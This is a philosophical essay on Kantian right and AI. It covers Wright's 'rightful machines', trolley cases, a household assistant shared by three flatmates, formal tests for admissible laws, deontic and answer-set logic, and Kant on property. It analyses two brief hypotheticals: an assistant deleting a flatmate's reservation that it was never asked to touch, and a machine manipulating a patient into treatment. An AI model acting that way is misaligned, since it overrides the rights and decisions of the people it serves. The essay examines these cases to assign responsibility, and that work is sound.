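Wright says that in the Driver case it seems rational to minimise the number of rights violations, which means turning the trolley. She calls minimising violations a "fallback ethical principle". But she also holds that justice normally forbids violating one person's rights for a greater good, and she recognises that preventing five violations looks like such a good. The person on the side track could still complain that the driver had wronged him.

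We can state the conflict formally. Let a be the act of turning the trolley, and let O(a) mean that the driver is obliged to do a. Her duty to the five gives O(a), and her duty to the one gives O(not-a). Nobody could consent to a law that enforced both duties, because the driver would face punishment whatever she did. Wright concludes that neither duty is rightfully enforceable until a legislature or court resolves the conflict, and that different places may resolve it differently. (A machine's logic should expose such conflicts so that somebody can resolve them, as Wright, in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, argues.)

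But the driver can't wait for a court. In 2019, Wright held that when no law covers the case, she may, in strictly legal terms, resolve it however she wishes. More recently, Wright has argued that the agent should first check by legal analysis that the duties really conflict, then look for a principle of justice that decides between them, and use an ethical principle such as minimising harm only if no such principle does. There must still be a reasonable legal argument for the choice.

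Minimising harm is a private ethical view, and under step 3 of Wright's argument nobody may impose a private answer on others. Even so, the fallback is probably consistent with Wright's premises for a driver in an emergency. The driver has to do something, and every option, including staying on course or tossing a coin, imposes some answer on somebody. The driver also doesn't override a public settlement, because there isn't one, and doesn't claim that the choice binds the next driver.

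The fallback is harder to defend when a manufacturer adopts it. A manufacturer that programs a whole fleet to turn is making a general rule about who dies, months in advance and with time to ask a regulator. This looks much more like private legislation. Wright holds that public law must resolve the dilemma, so a manufacturer that follows her argument should treat its own rule as a stopgap.

Her premises also don't show why the stopgap should minimise deaths. One possible argument, which she doesn't make, uses Kant's idea of a law to which everyone could consent. Six people might not know which of them will be alone on the side track, with each equally likely to be that person. Each would then have a 1 in 6 chance of dying if the driver always turns, and a 5 in 6 chance if she never does. So all six would have good reason to agree beforehand that she should turn.

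This argument would make minimising deaths a principle of justice as well as an ethical preference. But it depends on the assumption that everyone has the same chance of being in each place, and a worker whose job always puts him alone on the side track could reasonably reject the principle. The same calculation would also favour pushing the large man if each of the six people were equally likely to be him. Wright can block that result because settled law protects the large man, but by her own account no such law exists in Driver.

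### Doing right without motives

Wright wants builders to start with duties of right partly because outward conduct is enough to satisfy them, so a machine can fulfil them without having motives. But as Wright (2023) points out in *Humanity Compatible*, people can't program a machine to choose freely to do what is right because it is right, which only a free being could do.

Wright also expects duties of right to be easier to program, because the law has to specify them precisely. In 2019 she thought they should be "much easier" to capture than ethical duties, but in 2022 she claimed only that conformity should be "somewhat easier" to achieve. The later claim is safer, because even Driver depends on how far a duty of "reasonable care" extends, which a programmer can't simply look up.

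A person's intention often affects whether she has obeyed the law, although her motive doesn't. Taking someone's umbrella by mistake, for example, isn't theft. Wright describes the duty in Driver as a duty not to kill someone intentionally. If an assistant has no intentions, either it can't break such a duty or somebody has to replace intention with something observable, such as the instructions the assistant received and the information it had. That replacement seems workable, but programmers would then have to write part of a rule that they were supposed to take from public law.

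The word "maxim" in Kant's formula raises a related problem. Wright cites a later passage (6:390) to show that a duty of right doesn't depend on the maxim of the agent's end, so we can ignore what Ana hopes to achieve. But the test still needs a general description of what she is doing. "Locking a door" could be permissible for everyone, while "locking a flatmate out of the flat" could not, even when both describe the same movement of a bolt. So an assistant can do without maxims in the sense of inner policies, but it still needs a way to choose the right description.

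Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, gives maxims a much larger role. Sanwoolu would test an AI system's maxims against the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme principle of morality, in the version that tells people to act only on maxims they could will as universal laws. Like Wright, Sanwoolu doesn't think the system has to be a moral agent. Sanwoolu argues that transformer models, the type of neural network behind current chatbots, have a functional equivalent of human judgement that lets them form maxims from the morally relevant facts. Wright's theory doesn't depend on this claim, although an assistant using her standard would need some of the same skill to describe actions well.

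Doing without motives also helps Wright answer an objection from Ryan Tonkens, who asked in 2009 whether a Kantian may build moral machines. White, in *Autonomous Reboot*, presents the challenge as a dilemma. If a machine isn't free, it can't be a moral agent in Kant's sense, because it only follows rules that somebody gave it. If it is free, its makers have acted wrongly by creating it merely as a means to their own ends. They would also have made something that could choose to act immorally, when they wanted a reliable machine.

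Wright replies that an unfree machine can still be rightful, because right requires only outward conformity. This seems to answer the first half of the dilemma, as long as nobody claims that the machine deserves moral credit. She suggests that controls limited to duties of right might not violate a free machine's rights, because others may enforce such duties against anyone.

That reply is weaker because the company that installs the controls is a private party, and on Wright's own premises a private party may not impose its view of someone else's duties. The reply also doesn't address Tonkens's complaint that creating a free machine for our own purposes uses it merely as a means.

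This may not matter for current assistants. Benossi and Bernecker, in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics* (2022), argue that robots can't be autonomous in Kant's sense because their rules come from outside, whether engineers write them or the robots learn them from data. White is more optimistic about future machines and thinks people ought to build free ones and give them rights.

Guyer's dispute with scholars who think right is independent of morality also affects the reasons for building rightful machines. One of those scholars, Marcus Willaschek, denies that right depends on the categorical imperative. One of his reasons is that a categorical imperative seems to require people to do their duty because it is their duty, whereas right requires only outward compliance. Katz (2020), whose dissertation covers the exchange, sides with those who think right depends on ethics. So does Wright,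 who in 2019 traced the requirements on valid law "ultimately" to the categorical imperative.

If Willaschek is right, Wright needs another argument to show that a company acts immorally when it sells an assistant that violates people's rights. Her slogan that a moral machine must first be a rightful machine therefore fits Guyer's view better than Willaschek's.

### Whose act is it?

Kant's principle is a test of actions, and every action is done by someone. Suppose the flatmates have agreed that a reservation for the living room stands until the person who made it gives it up. Ana, who doesn't know that Ben has reserved the room, tells the assistant to get it ready for her party. The assistant finds Ben's reservation and deletes it, though Ana didn't ask it to. Ben has lost something he had a right to, but it isn't clear who took it from him.

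One answer is that the assistant did. But for Kant, a person is someone to whom we can impute actions (6:223), and Benossi and Bernecker conclude that robots don't meet his conditions for moral agency. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that current AI systems lack genuine agency, partly because they work within objectives that people programmed in advance. If we treat the deletion as the assistant's own act anyway, we can still object that reservations would protect nobody if every assistant had permission to delete any reservation that blocked a task. But Ben's complaint would then be against software that can't owe him anything.

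Another answer is that Ana deleted the reservation by means of the assistant. This works well when she orders exactly what happens, such as locking Ben out. Here she asked only for the room to be ready, a request every flatmate could be permitted to make. Whether she wronged Ben depends on how many of the assistant's actions count as hers. If they all do, she is responsible for steps she couldn't have foreseen, but if we count only what she asked for, we still have to explain who is responsible for the deletion.

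The remaining candidate is the provider. Wright's trolley cases support this choice, since she holds that the manufacturer of an autonomous trolley in Driver would face legal liability whichever way it programmed the trolley. The test then applies to a company's standing policy of letting its assistant delete one customer's reservation whenever another customer's request requires it. That policy fails, and Ben has a claim against somebody who can put things right. But the provider may be several companies, since one trained the model and another built the household app. A post on AIhub describes failures of such systems as "everyone's and no one's", because no single actor fully controls what they do.

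| Whose act it is | What the principle tests | Result in Ben's case |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's | Whether assistants may delete any reservation that blocks a task | Fails, but nobody owes Ben anything |
| Ana's | Whether flatmates may have the room made ready, or may have each other's reservations deleted | Passes for what she asked, fails if the deletion is hers too |
| The provider's | Whether a company may let its assistant delete one customer's reservation to serve another | Fails, and the company owes Ben a remedy |

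The choice also affects which defences are available. For Kant, a person who uses force in self-defence does no wrong. Wright notes that a machine can't raise this defence because it isn't a real person. If the assistant slams a door on someone who is attacking Ana, we can call it self-defence only if the act counts as Ana's.

It seems best to hold Ana responsible for what she orders and to hold whoever designed the assistant responsible for the means it was designed to pick without her knowledge. This division matters even when each request is permissible on its own. Suppose the room is free and Ana and Ben both ask for it at the same moment. The assistant can grant only one request, and the company decided which when it chose a rule such as "the latest message wins". The company's tie-breaking rule therefore needs testing too, and under step 3 it is a private answer that the company imposes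 on Ana and Ben unless they have accepted it.

### From cars to a shared assistant

Wright doesn't draw these conclusions about household assistants, but she comes closest in *Humanity Compatible*. There she discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should learn people's objectives from their behaviour while always remaining uncertain about them. Russell understands these objectives as preferences about how a person's whole future goes. Wright imagines a patient who knows a treatment would be good for her but refuses it because she fears the pain. A machine trying to satisfy the patient's preferences might decide that she really wants the treatment and manipulate her into having it. Wright would have the machine respect the patient's decision first and help her overcome her fear second.

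That rule is for one machine helping one person. It would require the assistant to respect Ana's will and Ben's will, but it would not specify what the assistant should do when they both want the same room.

The papers on rightful machines deal with conflicts between strangers on a road or a track who don't give the machine instructions. Detailed public law already covers much of what a vehicle may do to them. The three flatmates all instruct the same assistant, and much of what they argue about is too minor for any law to cover. But unlike a trolley with no brakes, their assistant can usually stop and ask.

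The first three steps of Wright's argument apply to the flat with little change, since Ana, Ben and Chen are equals who disagree in good faith and none of them may decide for the others. The priority of right applies only where some public law exists to take priority. If tenancy law gives Ben access to his home, the assistant can refuse to lock him out, even if Ana and Chen have excellent reasons for wanting him gone. For the party on Friday, it would have to find out whether the lease or the flatmates' own agreements settle the matter. If they don't, Wright's theory offers only a fallback that she designed for emergencies.

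## Turning the principle into a formal test

Before the household assistant uses any fallback, it has to confirm that the law and the flatmates' own agreements leave the question open. Programming this check requires a more exact version of Kant's principle than Kant gave. Neither he nor Wright wrote it out as a formal test of single actions, so the following test is a new reconstruction, and other readers of Kant might build it differently.

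### Which laws count

Let a situation s be a list of the facts that a law may take into account, such as who asked for a room first, who had it last week and who signed which lease. A law L gives each person i a domain L(i, s), which is the set of actions she may choose from in that situation. A law is admissible if it meets four conditions:

1. It is universal: when two people swap places, their domains swap too. If Ana may have the room because she asked before Ben, then Ben may have it whenever he asks before Ana. In symbols, L(π(i), π(s)) = π(L(i, s)) for every way π of swapping people.
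2. It is consistent: whatever each person chooses from her own domain, they can all carry out their choices together.
3. It agrees with everything that innate right and existing public law already settle.
4. It bans nothing needlessly: no other law that meets conditions 1 to 3 permits everything this one permits and something more.

Universality rules out "Ana always gets the room". It also stops a dictator from avoiding all conflicts of rights by giving every right to herself, a possibility Dowding and van Hees (2003) point out in *The Construction of Rights*. But universality only stops a law from naming people. "The tallest flatmate gets the room" passes, since Ben would get the room if he and Ana swapped heights. Somebody therefore has to decide which facts belong in s. Kant's requirement that everyone could consent to a law helps with the worst cases, such as his example of a class of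 subjects who inherit a privileged rank. It helps less in deciding whether a booking time is a better ground than a rota.

Universality and consistency together still allow some bad laws, so the formal conditions need input from outside. Suppose a law lets whichever flatmate gets home first lock the others out until morning, and lets the others enter only if nobody has locked the door. This law treats the flatmates alike, and they can all carry out their permitted choices. It fails only because of condition 3. Tenancy law gives each of them access to the flat, and innate right doesn't allow one person's freedom to depend on another's whim.

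Without condition 4, an admissible law could forbid everything that condition 3 doesn't already protect. No other action, however harmless, would then be permissible under every admissible law. Condition 4 compares two laws only when one permits everything the other does and something more. It never requires counting or weighing liberties, so it avoids Hart's objection.

### Compossibility

The consistency condition comes from the philosopher Hillel Steiner, who calls a set of rights "compossible" if everyone can exercise their rights at the same time without conflict. He thinks a theory of justice is plausible only if the rights it yields are compossible.

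Whether rights are compossible depends on how specific they are. Ana and Ben both have a right to use the living room, and they will sometimes be unable to exercise it at the same time. Steiner avoids this problem by applying his test to particular actions, such as using the living room this Friday from eight until eleven. A booking system works the same way, since it grants time slots rather than general rights.

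Dowding and van Hees object that this isn't what people usually mean by rights. A right to free speech covers a type of action, and people keep it even though two speakers can't stand on the same spot at the same moment. They also find Steiner's underlying account of freedom too demanding. On that account, two people can't both be free to post a letter in the same mailbox exactly two minutes from now, even if neither wants to. Since others could physically prevent most of what a person might do later, hardly anyone would be free to do anything beyond the next few seconds.

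They conclude that people can have rights they can't always exercise. This is consistent with the reconstruction, because a domain covers only what someone may do in one situation. For example, Ana keeps her general right to the living room even on a Friday when Ben may use it and she may not.

Steiner's test for conflicts is also too strict for an assistant. He treats two actions as incompatible if they overlap in space and time, or if they involve the same object at the same time. *A Reformulation of the Structure of a Set Compossible Rights* (2019) corrects this by noting that people can perform some overlapping actions together, so a lack of overlap guarantees compossibility but isn't necessary for it. For example, Ana and Ben can watch the same television in the same room. An assistant that rejected every double booking would forbid actions that harm nobody's freedom.

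### Some law or every law

Kant says that a right action can coexist with everyone's freedom under "a universal law". This could mean that at least one admissible law permits the action, or that every admissible law does. Suppose two people want the same room, and some admissible laws give it only to the first person while others give it only to the second. Either person may take the room under the first reading, but neither may under the second.

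Suppose Ben wants to revise in the living room on the night of Ana's party. Ana asked for the room at nine and Ben asked at 9:05. Ana had it last Friday. Chen has tossed a coin, and Ben won. The flatmates haven't adopted any rule, and the lease doesn't mention the matter.

| Possible law | Relevant fact | May Ana have the room? | May Ben have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | Ana asked five minutes earlier | Yes | No |
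| Alternation | Ana had it last Friday | No | Yes |
| Lottery | The coin came up for Ben | No | Yes |

All three laws are admissible, as long as each has a way to break ties. They treat Ana and Ben alike, never give the room to both, and don't leave it empty while somebody wants it.

If an action is allowed whenever at least one admissible law permits it, Ana may have the room under "first request" and Ben may have it under "alternation". The assistant would then have to let both of them use the room for things they can't do together. Permissions taken from different laws can conflict even when each law is consistent. If every admissible law has to permit the action, neither Ana nor Ben may use the room. This avoids the conflict but leaves the room empty, which nobody has a reason to want.

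A test with three verdicts avoids both results. An action is:

- right if every admissible law permits it;
- wrong if no admissible law permits it;
- undetermined if some admissible laws permit it and others forbid it.

Chen may read in his own bedroom on Friday under any admissible law, so that is right. Ana may not have the assistant lock Ben in his bedroom until the party is over, so that is wrong. Ana's and Ben's uses of the living room are both undetermined, meaning that the principle doesn't determine which of them may use it. This verdict doesn't permit either of them to go ahead.

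Two of the three laws in the table favour Ben, but this doesn't strengthen his case, because people can invent as many admissible laws as they like. Ana could propose, for example, that the room goes to whoever cleaned it last, or to whoever has had fewer visitors this month.

Showing that a case is undetermined is much easier than showing that an action is right or wrong. The assistant needs only one admissible law that permits the action and one that forbids it. To show that an action is right, it needs an argument that covers every admissible law, including laws nobody has thought of. Most such arguments will rely on condition 3, as when a lease makes a bedroom Chen's.

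The "some law" reading does have a proper use. Wright notes that several bodies of law could each be consistent and legitimate. A legislature may therefore enact any one of the admissible laws, and the flatmates may adopt any one of them by agreement. Ana can't pick the law that suits her without the others' agreement, because Ben could pick another with equal justification. Once the three have adopted a rota, the assistant only has to check whose turn it is.

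Wright compares a true dilemma of legal duties, which a public authority may resolve either way, to dividing zero by zero. Any number times zero is zero, so any number would work as the answer, and arithmetic gives no reason to pick one over another.

The conditions also cover perfect ties. Suppose Ana and Ben ask for the room at the same instant on the day they move in, and their situations are otherwise identical. Swapping them changes nothing, so a universal law must let both have the room or neither. Consistency rules out both, so neither may have it. A coin toss can break the tie because it creates a new fact that distinguishes them.

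### Sen's liberal paradox

An assistant could instead try to respect each person's domain by ranking the possible outcomes for the household as a whole and letting each flatmate's preferences determine the parts of the ranking that concern only her. The economist Amartya Sen proved that this can be impossible even with two people and three outcomes.

In his example, two people called the Prude and the Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either the Prude reads it, or the Lewd reads it, or nobody does. The Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let the Lewd enjoy it. The Lewd would like to read it, but he would enjoy the Prude's discomfort even more, and he thinks the worst outcome is that nobody reads it. The ranking then goes wrong in three steps:

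1. Whether the Prude reads the book or nobody does is the Prude's business, so "nobody" ranks above "the Prude".
2. Whether the Lewd reads the book or nobody does is the Lewd's business, so "the Lewd" ranks above "nobody".
3. Both would rather have the Prude read it than the Lewd, so "the Prude" ranks above "the Lewd".

The ranking runs in a circle. Whichever outcome the assistant picks, another one ranks above it.

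Step 3 relies on the Pareto principle, by which a group should rank one outcome above another if everyone in the group prefers it. Sen would give up this principle rather than let it override people's rights. Other writers would ignore "meddlesome" preferences, such as the Prude's wish to control what the Lewd reads. Dowding and van Hees think such preferences are hard to define, because people who care about each other also have preferences about each other's lives.

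Giving up the Pareto principle doesn't always help. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved a stronger result without it, in which each person decides between any two outcomes that differ only in a feature of their own life. Suppose Ana wants her bedroom light to match Ben's, while Ben wants the two lights to differ. If both lights are on, Ben prefers his off. Once his is off, Ana prefers hers off too. With both off, Ben prefers his on, and then Ana prefers hers on, so both lights are on again. Each of the four combinations therefore ranks below another, although each person has decided only about their own light.

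Gibbard himself later suspected that these paradoxes "create problems that do not really exist". A ranking has to satisfy everyone's preferences about their own affairs at once, but having a right to control your own light doesn't mean you will like the result.

Many theorists therefore describe rights with a game form, which lists the people involved, the strategies open to each, and the outcome of every combination of strategies, but not how much anyone likes the outcomes. Ana's right is her permission to turn her light on or off, and Ben has the same permission. Every combination of their choices leads to an outcome, so nobody has to construct a ranking.

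A related approach, which goes back to the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, treats rights as powers to guarantee certain outcomes. Ana can guarantee that her light is on, whatever Ben does. She can't guarantee that the lights match, so she has no right to matching lights.

Dowding and van Hees argue that powers alone don't capture rights. Someone who has ruined all her blue shirts in the wash can't wear one, but she still has the right to. A driver who misses an election because of heavy traffic has lost the power to vote, but nobody has infringed his right. Whether another person has infringed his right to vote can depend on whether that person meant to stop him from voting. The assistant would have to work out what people intended, as it would on Uleman's reading.

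The game form also has a drawback. If the Prude and the Lewd each decide only about their own reading, the Prude will leave the book alone and the Lewd will read it, though both would have preferred the Prude to read it instead. An assistant that respects domains has to accept outcomes that everyone involved likes less than some alternative. It could point out the alternative and let the two make a deal, but sharing a preference doesn't mean they have agreed to act on it.

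In a game form, Ana and Ben may both ask for the living room, and who gets it depends on whether the household uses first request, alternation or a lottery. The dispute is then about which of these rules to use. Theorists who use game forms usually take the permissible strategies as given, but the assistant can't, so it still needs the test with three verdicts.

### When existing rules conflict

Condition 3 assumes that existing law is consistent. In Wright's example of inconsistent law, one law requires drivers to stop at stop signs, another forbids stopping in front of military bases, and a local agency then puts up a stop sign in front of a base. Kant wrote that a collision of duties is inconceivable. This seems false as a description of real law, but Wright reads it as a demand that lawmakers remove such conflicts before anyone enforces the rules.

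The flatmates could easily create a conflict themselves. Suppose they sign an agreement that bookings are first come, first served, and a month later put up a rota for Fridays without noticing that the two can clash. One Friday, Ana has booked the living room first, but it is Ben's turn.

Logicians who study obligation and permission use deontic logic. In its standard version, an axiom rules out conflicting obligations, so a program can't accept both house rules as they stand. Simply dropping the axiom makes things worse. Let p stand for giving Ana the room and O(p) for an obligation to do so:

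1. The agreement gives O(p), and the rota gives O(not-p).
2. Separate obligations combine into one, so O(p and not-p).
3. In classical logic, a contradiction implies any statement q.
4. If something is obligatory, so is whatever it implies. Therefore O(q).

Since q could be anything, the assistant would now have a duty to delete all of Chen's photographs.

Logicians have tried to block this explosion at each step. Paraconsistent logics reject step 3, but most of them also lose some inferences that people need. For example, most can't derive that Smith must do alternative service from the premises that he must either fight or do alternative service and that he must not fight. Other logics restrict steps 2 or 4, for instance by allowing further obligations to be derived from an obligation only if the required act is permissible. They avoid the absurd results but leave both original duties in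 place. Wright thinks this misses the point, because nobody is required to decide which duty gives way.

She proposes a non-monotonic logic, in which a new fact can make us withdraw an earlier conclusion. If we hear that Chilly is a bird, we conclude that Chilly flies, but we withdraw that conclusion if we then hear that Chilly is a penguin. Legal rules would work the same way, as defaults that hold until we have reason to make an exception.

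Her main example comes from the legal philosopher Carlos Alchourrón. One statute requires courts to punish people who kill intentionally, and another forbids them to punish minors. A minor has killed someone intentionally. A court could defend two sets of conclusions, one in which it should punish the minor because she killed intentionally and one in which it shouldn't because she is a minor.

Sceptical reasoning accepts only what both sets have in common, that there is a killer and that she is a minor. Credulous reasoning, as Wright uses the term, adopts exactly one of the two sets. Wright argues that law needs credulous reasoning, although scepticism is often sensible when we are unsure about facts. The state will either punish the girl or not, and without an authoritative ruling it would wrong somebody either way. The ruling then guides further reasoning. If punishment always means prison,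 the court has a duty to imprison her only if it has ruled that it must punish her.

### Answer sets and the required ruling

Wright encodes this using answer set programming, in which a solver looks for every consistent set of conclusions that the program's rules support. In a rule, "not" before a statement means that the program can't derive it, while a minus sign means that the statement is false.

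Let k mean that the girl killed someone, m that she is a minor, and p that the court should punish her. A natural pair of rules, "punish killers unless they are minors" and "do not punish minors unless they are killers", doesn't settle whether p holds. The first rule doesn't apply because the girl is a minor, and the second doesn't apply because she is a killer. The only answer set is therefore {k, m}, which contains only the given facts.

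Wright's next version has these rules:

- Conclude p if k is true and the program can't derive −p.
- Conclude −p if m is true and the program can't derive p.

To find the answer sets, the solver guesses a set, removes every rule that the guess blocks, and checks whether the remaining rules produce exactly the same set. If it guesses {k, m, p}, p blocks the rule for −p. The remaining rule gives p, so the guess succeeds. The guess {k, m, −p} succeeds in the same way. If the solver guesses {k, m}, neither rule is blocked and the program derives both p and −p, so the guess fails.

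This version finds both possible rulings but doesn't record which statute gave way. Wright therefore adds a marker for an exception to each: q1 for the rule about killers and q2 for the rule about minors. She also adds the fact that somebody has taken an action, which allows the program to use these exceptions. Leaving out the facts that they all share, the answer sets are now:

| Answer set | Which rule has an exception? | What should the court do? |
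|---|---|---|
| q1, q2 | Both | No decision |
| q1, −p | Punish killers | Not punish her |
| q2, p | Do not punish minors | Punish her |

The answer set with two exceptions is consistent, but it leaves the case undecided. Wright excludes that set by requiring a ruling, which means that every answer set must contain either p or −p. Two answer sets remain, and Wright requires a legitimate public authority to select exactly one.

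The same program can model the flatmates' dispute over the living room. Let k mean that Ana booked first, m that it is Ben's turn, and p that Ana gets the room. If a ruling is required, there are two answer sets: Ana gets the room through an exception to the rota, or Ben gets it through an exception to the booking rule. The assistant can show the flatmates both outcomes and the exception each would require.

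This works because the flatmates have two rules that conflict. If they had no rule about the living room, the program couldn't derive p or −p, and requiring a ruling would leave it with no answer set. An engineer should make the assistant report these cases differently, because the flatmates need to add an exception to one of their rules in the first case and write a new rule in the second.

Some systems would resolve the conflict automatically by preferring the more specific rule. Wright doesn't want this built into the logic. Suppose the law says courts should punish killers but not soldiers, and all the soldiers in question have killed. The rule about soldiers is more specific, but a court may still have good reason to punish a soldier for a war crime. In the flat, a rota for Fridays is more specific than a general booking rule, but perhaps the three meant the rota to apply only when nobody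 had booked.

### How quickly the cases multiply

Each rule either has an exception in a given case or doesn't, so n rules allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of exceptions. Ten rules allow up to 1,024, and twenty allow up to 1,048,576. The solver can discard many of these because they are contradictory or lead to no decision.

Wright considers three rules for a case based on Kant's essay about lying to protect someone, in which a witness could save an innocent person by lying under oath. The "truth rule" obliges witnesses to tell the truth, the "may-lie rule" permits lying to prevent harm, and the "must-lie rule" requires it. Wright doubts that real law contains either of the last two rules, but includes them to show how the method works.

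| Rules with an exception | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Contradiction: the witness must tell the truth and must lie |
| May-lie | Contradiction: she must tell the truth and must lie |
| Must-lie | Contradiction: she must tell the truth but may lie |
| Truth and may-lie | Contradiction: she must lie but may not |
| All three | No ruling |
| May-lie and must-lie | She must tell the truth |
| Truth | She must lie |
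| Truth and must-lie | She may lie |

Three of the eight combinations remain. Kant would choose the one in which the witness must tell the truth, because he thinks courts couldn't function without a duty not to commit perjury.

The number of surviving answer sets can still grow quickly. Suppose a household has ten unrelated disputes, each between two conflicting rules. The twenty rules allow 1,048,576 combinations, of which 1,024 remain because each dispute has two possible rulings. That is too many for the flatmates to read through, but an assistant can ask them about unrelated disputes one at a time, as ten questions with two answers each. This is harder when the disputes are linked, for example when whoever gets the living room also has to pay for cleaning it.

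### Formal versions of the categorical imperative

Several researchers have turned Kant's ethics into logic, but most of their systems test a person's maxim, not whether people's outward choices can coexist. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, presents one such system, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, or FULL. A maxim in FULL has the form "I will do this action for this purpose". The system tests whether the action would still achieve its purpose if everyone with that purpose acted the same way. The maxim of making a false promise to get money fails, for instance, because nobody would believe such promises if everyone who needed money made them.

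FULL can give different verdicts on the same outward act. It permits a surgeon to cut a willing patient to save her life, but forbids cutting someone to murder her and take her job. The principle of right would also distinguish these cases, but by the patient's consent rather than the surgeon's purpose. The two tests differ more clearly over a person who never helps others because he wants more leisure. FULL forbids his maxim, since everybody needs help at some point to stay alive. Under Kant's principle of right, nobody may enforce a general duty to help. FULL also treats any maxim it can't prove permissible as forbidden, so it has no "undetermined" verdict.

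Earlier systems also concern ethics more than right. Olson describes Moshe Kroy's partial formalisation from 1976 as closer to the Golden Rule. He also notes that in 2018 Felix Lindner and Martin Mose Bentzen formalised Kant's rule about treating humanity as an end. In 2007, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia used answer set programming to model Kant's view of lying. Wright objects that Ganascia's program simply links lying to a loss of trust, so its answers only repeat the moral choices Ganascia made when he wrote it.

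Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, built a system that adds the circumstances to each maxim. It forbids lies but permits jokes, because a lie achieves its goal only if somebody believes it, whereas a joke can amuse people who know it is false. But including circumstances creates a loophole. A man could adopt the maxim "when my name is John Doe, I will lie to get easy money", which would still work if everyone adopted it, since few people have that name. Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims for this reason, but the wording of the action can cause similar trouble. For example, FULL might permit a murder that someone describes as destroying a collection of cells. Singh and Olson both rely on people to supply a suitable description. Whoever programs the household assistant would likewise have to decide whether a booking time, a rota or a flatmate's height belongs in the situation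 s.

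## Property and who may use what

Kant thought the duty to respect other people's belongings needed a separate argument, because innate right protects only a person's body and choices. Ben has a receipt for his bicycle, and Chen's name is next to a bedroom on the lease, but those facts alone don't explain why people who weren't party to the sale or the lease should have to leave the bicycle alone or stay out of the room. Kant's argument shows what makes a thing someone's, and why some disputes about things have no answer until people make a rule.

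### Holding a thing and having it

Suppose Ana is holding an apple. If Ben wrenches it from her hand, he wrongs her even if the apple isn't hers. Innate right is enough to explain this, because interfering with a person's body is interfering with the person. But if Ana puts the apple down and leaves the room, Ben can eat it without touching her. He then wrongs her only if the apple is still hers while she is away.

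For Kant, a thing is mine if other people would wrong me by using it without my consent, even when I'm not holding it. He therefore distinguishes physical possession from intelligible possession, which *Private right* defines as "possession of an object without holding it" (1996 Cambridge translation). Varden's *Kant on Property* gives the example of a wallet, which is still mine after I put it down on your table. By contrast, if I lie down on a patch of grass, you may not drag me off it, but lying there doesn't make the grass mine after I leave.

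The distinction between holding something and having a right to it matters for an assistant because no one physically holds most of what it handles. When Ben asks about Ana's files, her bank balance or her Friday booking, she isn't holding any of them. The assistant's access is a poor guide to what belongs to whom, since it may store passwords for all three flatmates and be able to open all their files and accounts.

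### Why it must be possible to own things

Kant argues that any usable thing must be something a person could own. In outline:

1. A thing is usable if people have the physical power to use it.
2. Suppose a law said that a certain usable thing could never belong to anyone.
3. People could use the thing in ways that are compatible with everyone's freedom.
4. The law would therefore put the thing out of use without protecting anybody's freedom.
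5. Right disregards what a thing is like and what people want it for, so it offers no other reason for the ban.
6. Therefore, it must be possible for someone to own the thing.

Kant calls the conclusion a postulate and says we couldn't derive it from the concept of right alone. He also calls it a permissive law, because it lets a person impose a duty on everyone else that they wouldn't otherwise have.

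Step 4 looks too quick. The flatmates could have a bicycle that nobody owns and anyone may ride when it is not in use, and it would still get plenty of use. *A Kantian Justification of Possession* notes that Kant seems to assume that possession is legitimate when he should be proving it. The paper finds a sound argument in Kant for limited rights to possess and use things, but not for private property.

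Kant could reply that someone who has a right to the bicycle only while she is sitting on it can't plan to ride it to work tomorrow, because anyone might take it overnight. That is a good reason to let her reserve it for the morning, but a weaker reason to let her sell it or leave it in the cellar for ten years while others walk. Still, the right to reserve things is enough for much of what the flatmates share. Nobody needs to own the living room or the washing machine, because people only need to know who may use them and when.

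### How one person's taking can bind everyone

Suppose Ana finds an armchair that its owner has abandoned on the pavement. On Kant's account, she acquires it in three steps. First, she takes control of the chair, for example by carrying it upstairs. Second, she gives a sign that she means to keep it and keep others from using it, perhaps by writing her name on it. Third, she appropriates it, which means that her choice counts as authorised by a general will that binds everyone to respect that choice.

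Ana can acquire the chair this way only if nobody already owns it, but she doesn't have to repair it. John Locke held that people come to own natural resources by mixing their labour with them. Kant treats labour as only one sign of possession, and points out that other signs take less effort. Someone who works on land that already belongs to another person gains no right to it by doing so.

Ana can take the first two steps by herself. The third is harder to explain, because Ben now has a duty to leave the chair alone, though nobody asked for his consent. In *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, a chapter of *Force and Freedom*, Ripstein argues that this differs from how people usually get in each other's way. While Ana stands by the window, Ben can't stand in the same spot, but he already had a duty not to push her. With the chair, he has a new duty, which continues even when she is at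 work.

The philosopher A. John Simmons doesn't find it especially puzzling that one person can impose duties on others, since people seem to do it all the time. They write wills, register patents, take over public tennis courts, buy rare stamps that other collectors were saving up for, and lead groups of children along quiet trails. Ripstein replies that wills, patents and public courts all depend on public rules that give people the power to change what others may do. He argues that the stamp buyer and the walk leader don't create new duties. The other collectors already had to leave the stamp alone when the dealer owned it, and they can still make the new owner an offer.

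Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat and an AI assistant. If the flatmates have agreed on a system for booking the living room, Ana's booking binds Ben because he helped to give her the power to make it. If they have no system and Ana tells the assistant "the living room is mine on Fridays", her message alone does not bind Ben.

The reply is less convincing for informal customs. Someone who leaves a towel on an empty beach while she swims seems to have some claim to the spot when she comes back, even if no authority has made a rule about towels. For Ripstein, a custom doesn't bind people who never accepted it, however well it works for everybody. The custom may still be a good reason to leave the towel alone.

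Kant solves the problem with a general law that authorises everyone to acquire things in the same way. When Ana takes an abandoned chair, she acts on her own but uses a power that the law has given to all. Requiring everyone to consent to each acquisition wouldn't work, because any one person could then stop Ana from using the chair, and her use of things would depend on other people's private wishes.

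### Provisional and conclusive ownership

Kant thinks that people can own things in the state of nature, but only provisionally. The first person to take control of something holds it in anticipation of a public law that could confirm her claim. She may resist people who want to take it from her and who refuse to live under common laws. Her ownership becomes conclusive in the civil condition. Some interpreters doubt that ownership is possible at all in the state of nature.

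Kant says a provisional owner doesn't lose her claim to a thing just because everyone else wants her to give it up. Their will is still one-sided, so they have no better title to dispute her claim than she has to assert it.

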